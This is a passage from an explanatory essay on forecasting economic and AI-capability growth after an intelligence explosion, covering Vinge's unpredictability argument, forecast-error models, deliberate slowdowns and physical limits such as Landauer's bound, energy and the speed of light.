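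Only 5.2 per cent of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between the AI capability scenarios. The rest came largely from different views of how the economy would respond to the same AI. One forecaster, who writes Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of 32 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050. Over twenty years, growth of 3.5 per cent a year doubles an economy, while 32 per cent makes it more than 250 times as large.

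The survey is good evidence of what informed people believe, but weaker evidence about growth after an intelligence explosion. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many tasks but not all, so the weak links remain. No forecaster has a record of predicting how an economy responds to machines that can do most human work, because no such economy has existed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links.

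### Harder problems and one-off gains

Thorstad questions whether the explosion in capability will happen at all. He argues that the claim that machines will come to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In his view, it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

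His second reason for doubt is that the easiest discoveries tend to be made first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Even Moore's law continued only because the industry kept adding people and money. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18.

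Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as the returns to research stay above 1. Thorstad's best-known example is evidence against his argument. In those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times to make up for the 18-fold fall in research productivity. That gives returns of about 5. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up dramatically.

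Transistors are not equivalent to researchers, and returns to research vary widely between fields. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for the whole economy is well below the threshold, while Eth and Davidson's range for AI software includes values above and below it. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to doubt that capability would explode on its own, but they don't rule it out. They would also slow economic growth, unless robots and factories could make up for the shortage of ideas by building more of themselves.

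The philosopher Magnus Vinding has a broader reason to expect no explosion. He distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence", an individual's cognitive abilities and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon. He also contrasts two models of what has driven growth.

In the first model, human thinking is the main driver of progress and its main bottleneck. Once machines think better than people, that bottleneck disappears, and the economy may double in months or weeks. In the second, thinking is only one of many bottlenecks, along with scientific instruments, mines, factories and energy supplies. Self-improvement has been going on for centuries across the whole economy, as each generation of tools helps to make the next. When AI overtakes people at thinking, the other bottlenecks remain, so progress continues at roughly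 its present pace.

Vinding favours the second model because tools and knowledge have changed over the past 20,000 years, while human brains hardly have. Some people 20,000 years ago may have had larger brains than today's average. He argues that suddenly losing combustion engines or telecommunications in 1950 would have stopped growth until people had rebuilt them.

The history shows that clever individuals achieve little without tools. But brains stayed the same throughout, so it can't show what would happen if thinking became a million times more abundant. An economy that depends on engines can still grow much faster when it gets more engineers. Vinding is in effect making a weak-link argument in which many of the links are not human, so replacing people doesn't remove them. If he is right, these links would limit both economic output and any AI capability that depends on building or testing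 things in the physical world. How strict the limit is depends on how quickly AI could improve them, which his two models don't establish.

Many technologies also give productivity only a one-time boost. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith points out that firms usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity then rises very quickly where the technology is used, but the rise soon ends. Studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines found this pattern, which Smith describes as many small local singularities. An economy can replace its steam engines with electric motors only once. AI would follow the same pattern if each improvement opened up a limited set of uses, but growth would last longer if new uses kept appearing before the gains from old ones ended.

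### A chosen slowdown

People might also slow AI down on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Supporters of pacing usually want more time for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A deliberate slowdown would directly limit AI capability, but it would limit economic output only to the extent that output depended on better AI.

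Smith thinks slowing AI progress would hardly help against an intelligence explosion. If the explosion starts once AI reaches a certain level, halving the speed of progress would only delay it, perhaps from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it. He can imagine governments frightened enough to slow AI down, but not to stop it, because each would fear that someone else would go ahead. He also expects the extra years to be of little use, since alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

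His arithmetic is sound for a slowdown that ends when the explosion begins. But if the same measures continued afterwards, they would change the growth rate as well as the date, possibly by lengthening Ord's minimum time per round. Suppose each round doubled research efficiency. Monthly rounds would multiply efficiency by 4,096 in a year, while a rule that required six months of testing before any system could help build its successor would limit the gain to fourfold. Growth would still be fast, but people could follow what was happening and decide whether to continue.

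Such a rule would have to apply to everyone able to run the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but argue that this would generally require lasting cooperation between countries and control over many developers, all with large incentives to break the rule. Cheaper training would make this harder every year. Eth and Davidson estimated that algorithms were doubling in efficiency every six months in early 2025. If that pace continued, a training run that only a few companies could afford would cost about a thousandth as much after five years. A slowdown would have to cover research on algorithms as well as the largest training runs to keep the number of developers small.

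## The case that the future cannot be forecast, and how far forecasts reach

Every forecast so far assumes that people can say something useful about a world in which minds better than theirs do the research. The mathematics professor and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted this. If he is right, his doubt applies to AI capability, research efficiency and economic output, because all three would depend on what those minds decide to do.

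### Vinge's claim

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers noticed this problem early because they had to write specific stories about future technology. They had once placed unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now they found that their extrapolations led to the unknowable within a few decades.

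Vinge's argument rests on a comparison with animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected that machines running such tests much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

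He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. If AI systems were only fast, a forecaster could start from the discoveries people were likely to make without them and move the dates earlier. That method fails for minds of a better kind, which Vinge thought was the case that mattered.

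The strongest form of the claim that the future cannot be forecast appears in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this view, you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it will move. The future after such minds exist would therefore be absolutely unpredictable.

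Vinge did not go quite that far. He had only analogies for what would follow the singularity, but he made a forecast about growth when he predicted that it would probably arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also predicted that competition would defeat any attempt to ban it, and he expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information at much higher rates than speech or writing allows. Even his thirty-year date came from extending the steady curve of progress in computer hardware.

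### Predicting the winner without the moves

Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves and be as strong as Deep Blue. But Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that someone who can't predict the moves can still predict the outcome. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. His best guess is the move that looks strongest to him, and he would guess the same move for a weaker grandmaster. Because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still predict who will probably win.

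In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that coins have the same property, since nobody can predict each toss but about half of a large number will be heads. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar comparison with a pinball machine but points out a difference. Someone who knows the odds of every bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but someone who knows the odds of each of Kasparov's moves can't predict the result of his game without also knowing that he is trying to win.

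One reason people can predict an outcome without predicting its steps is that many small independent events average out. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will be between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Smooth curves in technology may arise partly this way, from the separate work of thousands of engineers. The averaging fails if the events depend on each other, for example if one discovery changes what every research group does next.

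A chess player, by contrast, works towards a known goal and adjusts to whatever happens on the way. The rules of chess set that goal, but no rule sets the goals of AI systems after an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore weakest for these systems, which are also where Vinge's doubt is strongest.

Forecasters may be able to predict pressure towards growth even without knowing what goals AI systems will have. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that in a society of competing AI systems, those that try to acquire computing power will spread and the others will disappear, whatever goals they started with. The survivors would quickly use up any available resources. The argument requires many competing systems, though, and Hutter accepts that a single dominant mind or a tightly regulated society could behave quite differently.

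It also gives no growth rate. Kasparov's opponents could be fairly sure of losing and still not know whether the game would last 25 moves or 60. Past games between strong and weak players would help them estimate its length, but there are no past intelligence explosions from which to estimate growth.

Some predictions are therefore possible despite Vinge's objection. A forecaster can predict outcomes where the goals are clear, limits that no invention can break, such as the conservation of energy, and average rates so long as many separate contributions produce them. Methods, particular inventions and new goals remain unpredictable. This affects some of the earlier arguments. For example, Ord's faster exponential does not require a list of future inventions, but it does require that none of them removes the minimum time per round, which is a claim about methods.

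### The view from inside and from outside

Hutter asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual world of software minds running on a fixed amount of matter, which they turn into better and better computers. Events in that world would soon be too fast for people outside to follow. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually they could no longer record them, and could measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, such as how much heat the machines gave off.

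Even a complete recording might not help, because efficient minds have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still associate what they were watching with intelligence.

If the thoughts of the minds inside sped up as much as their surroundings, their lives would feel the same as before, except that the outside world would appear to slow down. So the same growth can follow a different curve depending on whose time is used to measure it. The researchers in the earlier example, who run on the chips they design, need two years of their own time for each doubling of chip speed. Chip speed grows exponentially without end in their time, but reaches infinity after four years in ours.

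Whether growth is exponential or faster therefore depends on whose time we measure it in. Forecasts normally use calendar time, because laws, factories and human lives follow it.

If extra computing power creates more minds rather than faster ones, no individual speeds up. The society might invent more per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who take a decision and how intelligent it is. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. People outside the society could still measure its electricity use, number of chips and output of ordinary goods, but they might be unable to check whether a forecast of AI capability was right.

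### How quickly forecast errors grow

"Unpredictable" is too crude a word for most forecasts, which get worse with distance at some rate that people can measure. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured it for the unit costs of technologies, which are closer to research efficiency than to AI capability. They describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

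y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a typical size s. The older method fits a trend line to the data and treats every departure from it as temporary, so an unusually expensive year has no effect on the next. In a random walk, each shock shifts the cost permanently and the next year starts from the new level, so errors accumulate even for a forecaster who knows the drift exactly.

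In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, by averaging the last m yearly changes, and then extends it h years ahead. The error has two parts: the mistake in the drift, multiplied by h, and the sum of all the shocks in between. The expected squared error, in units of s², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The accumulated shocks give the term h, and the error in the estimated drift gives h²/m. The fraction in front allows for the forecaster also having to estimate s from a short record. The two terms are equal when h equals m, so the drift term is larger when the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back. The table shows the typical error for a technology with yearly shocks of 10 per cent.

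| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 past changes | Typical error, 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | factor of 4.1 | factor of 1.8 |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each year in each record, they used only the previous five changes in cost to forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

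The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With a correction for this, the formula fitted well. In long-range forecasts, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though for forecasts of up to 11 years the difference could have been chance.

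The method gives a range instead of a single number. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, after their price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. If that trend continued, they would cost about 15 cents per watt in 2030. With Farmer and Lafond's figures for the shocks, the 95 per cent range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5 per cent.

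The choice of technologies biases the test in the method's favor. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 because they had improved over their whole records, which a forecaster could not have known at the start. A forecaster who trusted every promising trend would also have followed some that stopped.

A structural break, a lasting change in the trend, is a bigger problem. For example, the cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then started to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several breaks, so the errors they measured include the effects of those breaks. They found that breaks had not been large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

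An intelligence explosion would be a larger break than any of those. Suppose the natural logarithm of a cost has been falling by 0.1 a year, and just after the forecast it starts falling ten times as fast. Five years later, a forecast that assumed the old pace will be too high by a factor of 90. Without the break, a forecast based on 33 years of data, with shocks the size of those for solar panels, would typically have been off by a factor of about 1.5. A longer record would not help, because the extra data would also come from before the break.

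The forecaster has to start a new record after the break, and the formula gives no value until that record contains at least four changes. If growth settled into a faster exponential, the new record would soon be useful. With monthly doublings and monthly measurements, it would contain twelve changes after a year. If the growth rate kept rising, the drift would never be constant, and the forecaster would have to guess the law by which it was changing.

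One possible remedy is to base forecasts of progress on effort instead of time. According to Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, so a forecast based on it predicts that costs will fall faster when production speeds up. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares such forecasts with ones based on time alone and finds that their errors are usually similar in size and direction.

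That is to be expected, because production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and the two methods make nearly the same forecast when it does. The record therefore can't show which method would stay accurate if production suddenly accelerated. Estimates of the returns to research have the same weakness, because nobody has tested them with research effort growing nearly as fast as it would in an intelligence explosion.

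### Small differences in the growth exponent

Growth could be hard to forecast even without random shocks. Suppose only the exponent p varies in the growth equation, while k = 0.7 a year and A starts at 1, so that A roughly doubles in the first year.

| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1.0 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 33 | 74 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 170,000 |
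| 14 | 930 | 18,000 | 98 quadrillion |

After one year the highest value is 5 per cent above the lowest, a difference smaller than a typical yearly shock in many of Farmer and Lafond's records. After ten years the highest value is more than 800 times the lowest. The third curve goes to infinity a few months after year 14.

A real forecaster wouldn't know k either and would choose it to fit the data, but that narrows the gap only a little. If we adjust k so that all three curves have the same value after one year, they still reach about 230, 1,100 and 79,000 after ten.

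The spread is much smaller if the forecast is the date when growth will reach a given level. With k = 0.7, a thousandfold gain takes 14 years when p is 0.9, 10 years when p is 1 and 7 years when p is 1.1. These times differ by a factor of two, while forecasts of how far growth will have gone in ten years differ by a factor of 800. The date is also often the more useful forecast for people who need to prepare for a particular capability.

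### Horizons in years and in doublings

A forecast horizon can be measured in years or in amount of growth, and an intelligence explosion would change how much growth happens in a year. Suppose forecasters can see ten doublings of research efficiency ahead. That is five years if efficiency doubles every six months, but only ten months if it doubles every month.

When growth is faster than exponential, the forecast horizon also keeps shrinking. In the earlier example with p = 1.1, the first ten doublings took seven and a half months, the next ten take less than four, and the ten after that take less than two. A forecaster whose skill stayed the same could predict only half as far ahead in calendar time after each thousandfold gain.

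Whether the forecast horizon is a fixed number of doublings depends on where the surprises come from. If they come from the research itself, such as a method that unexpectedly works, then research that runs ten times as fast brings them ten times as often, and it makes sense to measure the horizon in doublings. But faster research doesn't make wars, elections or earthquakes more frequent, so if only such outside events mattered, faster growth would let forecasters see more doublings ahead. At one doubling every two years, ten doublings would take twenty years and span several changes of government. At one a month, they would take ten months and might span none.

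Farmer and Lafond's data suggest that surprises from within the technology may increase faster than that. Across their 53 technologies, the size of the shocks rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. Their fitted line gives yearly shocks of about 10 per cent for a technology whose cost halves every seven years, and about 40 per cent for one whose cost halves every 17 months.

If the forecaster knows both trends exactly, the typical error for the slow technology reaches a factor of two after about 52 years, by which time the cost has halved between seven and eight times. For the fast technology, the error reaches that size after three years, when the cost has halved slightly more than twice. The forecast horizon is therefore shorter for the fast technology in halvings as well as in years.

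This comparison is across technologies, and a single technology that speeds up might behave differently. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the pattern in advance. They suggest that investors may accept more risk for faster improvement, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. If the second explanation is right, ten doublings is an optimistic horizon for an intelligence explosion.

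### The human record at long range

Good evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment takes at least ten years, and that people on both sides of the argument tend to cite old forecasts that suit them. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected some forecasts that were precise enough to score. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of forecasters to estimate the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the 25 years had passed.

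The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders.

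These results are evidence against the view that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but the test was about as favourable to forecasters as one could be. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, and they warn that they posed easy questions in a placid period. They also asked only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Over the 25 years, nuclear status changed in only 12 per cent of cases and borders in 23 per cent. Growth after an intelligence explosion might bring far more change than that in a month.

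Their questions about nuclear war are more worrying. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5 per cent, and other forecasters put it at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because no attack came. If one had come before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. When no break occurs, the forecasters who gave it the lowest odds have the best records. Those records are little evidence of who would foresee a break, and no evidence of who could forecast growth after one.

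Tetlock and colleagues don't think a result of this kind will settle the argument, because neither those who call long-range forecasting futile nor those who defend it have said in advance what evidence would change their minds. Each side can therefore explain away results it dislikes. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on questions beforehand and stake their reputations on the answers.

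### Better forecasters and known ceilings

The human forecasting record may also be the wrong guide. AI systems that get better at research would probably get better at forecasting too, and in 2026 an AI system won a seasonal cup run by the forecasting website Metaculus. The cup tests forecasts over months, so the win is weak evidence about forecasts over decades. But if growth were fast enough to make the horizon ten months, skill at forecasting months ahead might matter most.

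Better forecasters would extend the horizon only slowly. In the example with k = 0.7 and p near 1, a ten-year forecast is accurate to within a factor of two if the forecaster knows p to within about 0.03. For a twenty-year forecast to be as accurate, the forecaster must know p to within about 0.007, so doubling the horizon requires four times the precision. In a random walk, even a perfect measurement of the trend leaves the uncertainty from future shocks.

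Vinge's objection also applies to AI forecasters. Each generation would have to predict what a more capable successor will do, as people do today. It might do better than people, since its successor could be only slightly more capable, but the advantage would fade with each further generation it tried to predict.

The better reply to Vinge is that a ceiling can be easier to forecast than the path towards it. Suppose the three curves in the table above all had to stop at a million. The one with p = 1.1 would get there in under 11 years, the exponential in about 20 and the one with p = 0.9 in about 43. A forecast for year 10 would be uncertain by a factor of more than 800. Uncertainty would be greatest in the middle years and disappear once all three curves had reached the ceiling, so a forecast for year 50 would be certain.

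Farmer and Lafond apply the same reasoning to coal. Fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal shows no long-term trend. Power plants already turn about a third of the fuel's heat into electricity. Even if they became twice as efficient and everything except the fuel became free, the cost would fall only fivefold. We can calculate this limit without foreseeing any particular improvement in power plants. By comparison, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of around 2,330 over about 57 years.

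Solar power also shows how a known limit can mislead forecasters. The limit on coal was real, but it did not limit the cost of electricity, because solar offered another way to generate it. After an intelligence explosion, unpredictable inventions would make a limit on any one method of little use to forecasters. Only a limit on what every possible method could achieve would hold, and it would help them predict the next few decades only if growth could reach it by then.

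## Physical limits and the ways growth could end

Physics sets limits that apply to every possible method, and some of them can be calculated from a few constants of nature. People who expect very different kinds of growth after an intelligence explosion mostly agree that growth would end at some limit. It is much less clear which limit growth would reach first, and whether it would fade out, continue in stages or collapse.

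The possible limits on growth, from nearest to farthest, are the design of the first self-improving AI, its training data, its algorithms, chip technology, energy, matter and the speed of light. The first three limit AI capability and research efficiency. The other four limit how much computing is possible, and energy, matter and the speed of light also limit economic output.

### Design, data and algorithms

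The first limit on growth could be the AI system that starts the explosion. Ord thinks progress might stall because of limitations in that system, or because the size and complexity of its successors make them hard to improve. A system that accepts only changes that help immediately can get stuck at a design that no such change improves, even when much better designs exist. Nobody knows how far AI could improve before reaching this limit. The limit might be temporary, since researchers could start again from a different design.

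Training data could be the next limit. Much of what skilled people know is hard to put into words or depends on circumstances that nobody wrote down, so Ord thinks even a very intelligent system might be unable to learn some skills. AI systems could collect the missing data themselves, but thinking faster would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. The limit is probably further away for some skills than for others, and Ord does not estimate how far.

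Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how far algorithms could improve, though the research note expresses limited confidence in its methods. It puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 computing operations and guesses that training GPT-6 would need 10^29, so matching the brain would make training 100,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden estimate that data and algorithms better than the brain's might add a further factor of between ten thousand and ten billion. The total gain is between 10^9 and 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12, or a trillionfold. Ord adds that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible algorithm, so growth could level off well below this ceiling unless someone found a different approach.

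### Chips and heat

The distance to the limits is easier to estimate for chips, because engineers can measure how many operations a chip performs per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of present silicon transistor technology. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

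Part of the energy a chip uses goes into switching transistors. Each transistor has to store enough energy that random heat doesn't flip it, and even a very efficient design switches about 30 of them per operation. Charging the wires between them probably takes more energy. That energy has hardly fallen in the past one or two decades, and making the wires thinner slows the signals.

The gap has not closed much since 2023. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the peak efficiency of Nvidia's newest chip at about 2.5 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 190-fold improvement. The previous chip was more efficient, at about 4 × 10^13 by Sharma's figures, because the new one draws much more power, though it also moves data faster. Over a longer period, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40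 per cent a year. At that pace a 200-fold gain would take 16 years, or about a year and a half if AI researchers made progress ten times as fast.

A different technology could go further, up to a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per eight-bit operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, some three million times what chips achieve today.

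The heat comes from erasing information, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of motion never destroy information, so an erased bit ends up in the random movement of molecules. Only operations that lose information have to produce this heat. If the operation AND gives the answer 0, its two inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the answer doesn't show which. A computer that also keeps the inputs loses no information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run in this reversible way, in principle with no minimum amount of heat.

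Landauer's limit applies to computers that erase information. It also depends on temperature, and at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit could take a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

Lloyd calculated a limit that reversible computers can't get round either. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is clearly distinct from it, so it can perform at most

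2E/(πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't help, because each then gets less energy and runs more slowly. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Nvidia's newest chip performs about 5 × 10^16, so the gap is a factor of roughly 10^34. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach this limit. Yet it is only 113 doublings away, which monthly doublings would cover in under ten years.

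### Energy

Energy could limit computing long before then. According to Sharma, the world's data centers drew an average of 47 billion watts in 2024, or 0.24 per cent of the energy humanity uses. Epoch AI reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the total for all data centers grew as fast, it would equal humanity's present energy use in a little over seven years.

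Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts (20 trillion). The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 19 trillion times as much, or about 44 doublings. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,300 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 44 years, and if it doubled every month, it would take less than four, so faster growth has to end earlier.

This calculation shows when growth at a given rate would have to stop, but not whether anyone could build the equipment that fast. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people now use, so energy use could double fewer than 12 times before reaching that limit. After that, most of the collectors would have to be in space, where trips between planets take today's spacecraft months or years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026)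 points out that hardly anyone has studied how long AI systems would need to build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star. The one such analysis it found is Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which could double within weeks if robots supplied plenty of labour.

The table shows how much AI could grow before reaching each limit that researchers have estimated. Forethought's energy figures allow for more growth than the comparison with all of humanity's energy use, because they start from the small share of electricity that AI chips use today.

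| Ceiling | What would grow | Room left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Efficiency of AI software | 10^12 (range 10^9 to 10^15) | 40 |
| Present chip technology | Operations per joule | about 200-fold | 8 |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | Operations per joule | about 3 million-fold | 22 |
| Solar power on Earth | Energy for AI chips | about 300,000-fold | 18 |
| The Sun's whole output | Energy for AI chips | about 3 × 10^14 | 48 |

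Gains in software, chips and energy multiply each other, so their doublings add up. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by a factor of at most 10^23 (76 doublings) with energy captured on Earth, and 10^32 (106 doublings) with all the Sun's energy. At one doubling a month, even the larger limit would be reached in less than nine years.

### Matter and the speed of light

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, uses an argument from Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, to show that even ordinary economic growth can't last. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size within 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20 years.

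Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* addresses readers' objection that output measures value, and that people might get more and more value out of the same materials. In a discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a commenter who had written a paper on the subject with Sandberg argued that physics limits value too. He suggested that the most efficient possible emulation of a human brain would imply a fairly low bound on exponential growth beyond the next 10,000 years.

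Services can improve without using more material, so the economy could plausibly keep growing on constant materials for the next century or two. But growing at 2 per cent a year for a thousand years on the same materials would require 400 million times as much value from every kilogram. An economy that doubled every month would need the same improvement within two and a half years.

Karnofsky's limits are also generous, because they assume the economy can use the whole galaxy. Nothing that leaves Earth can travel more than 20 light-years in 20 years, while the galaxy's mass extends about 129,000 light-years from its center. Once an economy uses everything nearby, it can grow only as fast as it can reach new matter.

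If it expands in all directions at a constant speed v, after t years it fills a sphere with the volume

V = (4/3) × π × (vt)³

This volume increases by 4πv³t² per year, and dividing by V gives a growth rate of 3/t. The volume grows by about 30 per cent a year after 10 years of expansion, 3 per cent after 100 years and 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years. After year 130, the rate is below the 2.3 per cent in the energy example.

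The result doesn't depend on the speed v. Ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth of the volume that light could reach, but that volume would grow by the same percentage each year. Faster ships therefore can't restore exponential growth, and since nothing travels faster than light, the volume can't grow faster than the cube of time for long. Ord also describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic". In the growth equation, cubic growth has an exponent p of 2/3, because new matter comes only from the surface of the sphere, and the surface area grows as the volume to the power 2/3.

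The speed of light would also slow communication within very large computers. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock tick of a modern AI chip. In a swarm of computers as wide as the Earth's orbit, a signal would take more than half an hour to cross the swarm and return. Such a swarm could do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but each round of improvement that required all its parts to exchange information would take a minimum time that no algorithm could shorten.

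### How growth could end

The gentlest ending is a smooth levelling-off, but even this could come suddenly. Ord describes growth near a ceiling with the equation

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

where f(A) is the growth without any limit and K sets the height of the ceiling. If f(A) is A, this is ordinary logistic growth, whose percentage rate falls from the beginning, so an observer gets some warning.

If f(A) is A², the percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches 58 per cent of its ceiling, when less than one doubling is left. Someone watching only the growth rate would see the fastest growth ever just before the end. They would see growth slow much sooner if the limit took effect gradually, as in the earlier example where the returns to research fell a little with every doubling. Nobody knows which kind of limit AI research would meet.

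A limit can also apply to how fast something grows instead of how large it can get. If rockets could launch only a fixed amount of equipment each year, the total in space would grow linearly. A minimum generation time might cap the percentage growth rate, which would still allow exponential growth.

Growth could also end in stages, because algorithms, chips and energy could reach their limits at different times. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms doubles every month, the efficiency of chips every six months and AI's energy supply every year, until each reaches its ceiling in the table, taking Landauer's limit for chips and solar power on Earth for energy. Effective compute would at first double 15 times a year. Algorithms would reach their limit after 40 months, and effective compute would then double three times a year. Chips would reach their limit late in year 11, after which effective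 compute would double once a year until energy reached its limit in year 18 and growth stopped.

This would be a chain of S-curves like Kurzweil's, except that growth would slow along the chain because the later curves depend on factories and power stations. With collectors in space, growth could continue beyond year 18. If the collectors were late, the economy might plateau for years, and growth would seem to have ended. After the last stage, cubic expansion could continue for a very long time, but people used to growth of a few per cent a year would hardly notice it as growth.

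Karnofsky considers a worse ending, in which a global catastrophe such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster destroys much of the economy or kills everyone. He notes that we wouldn't expect a collapse from looking at the curves of past growth, but we know one is possible.

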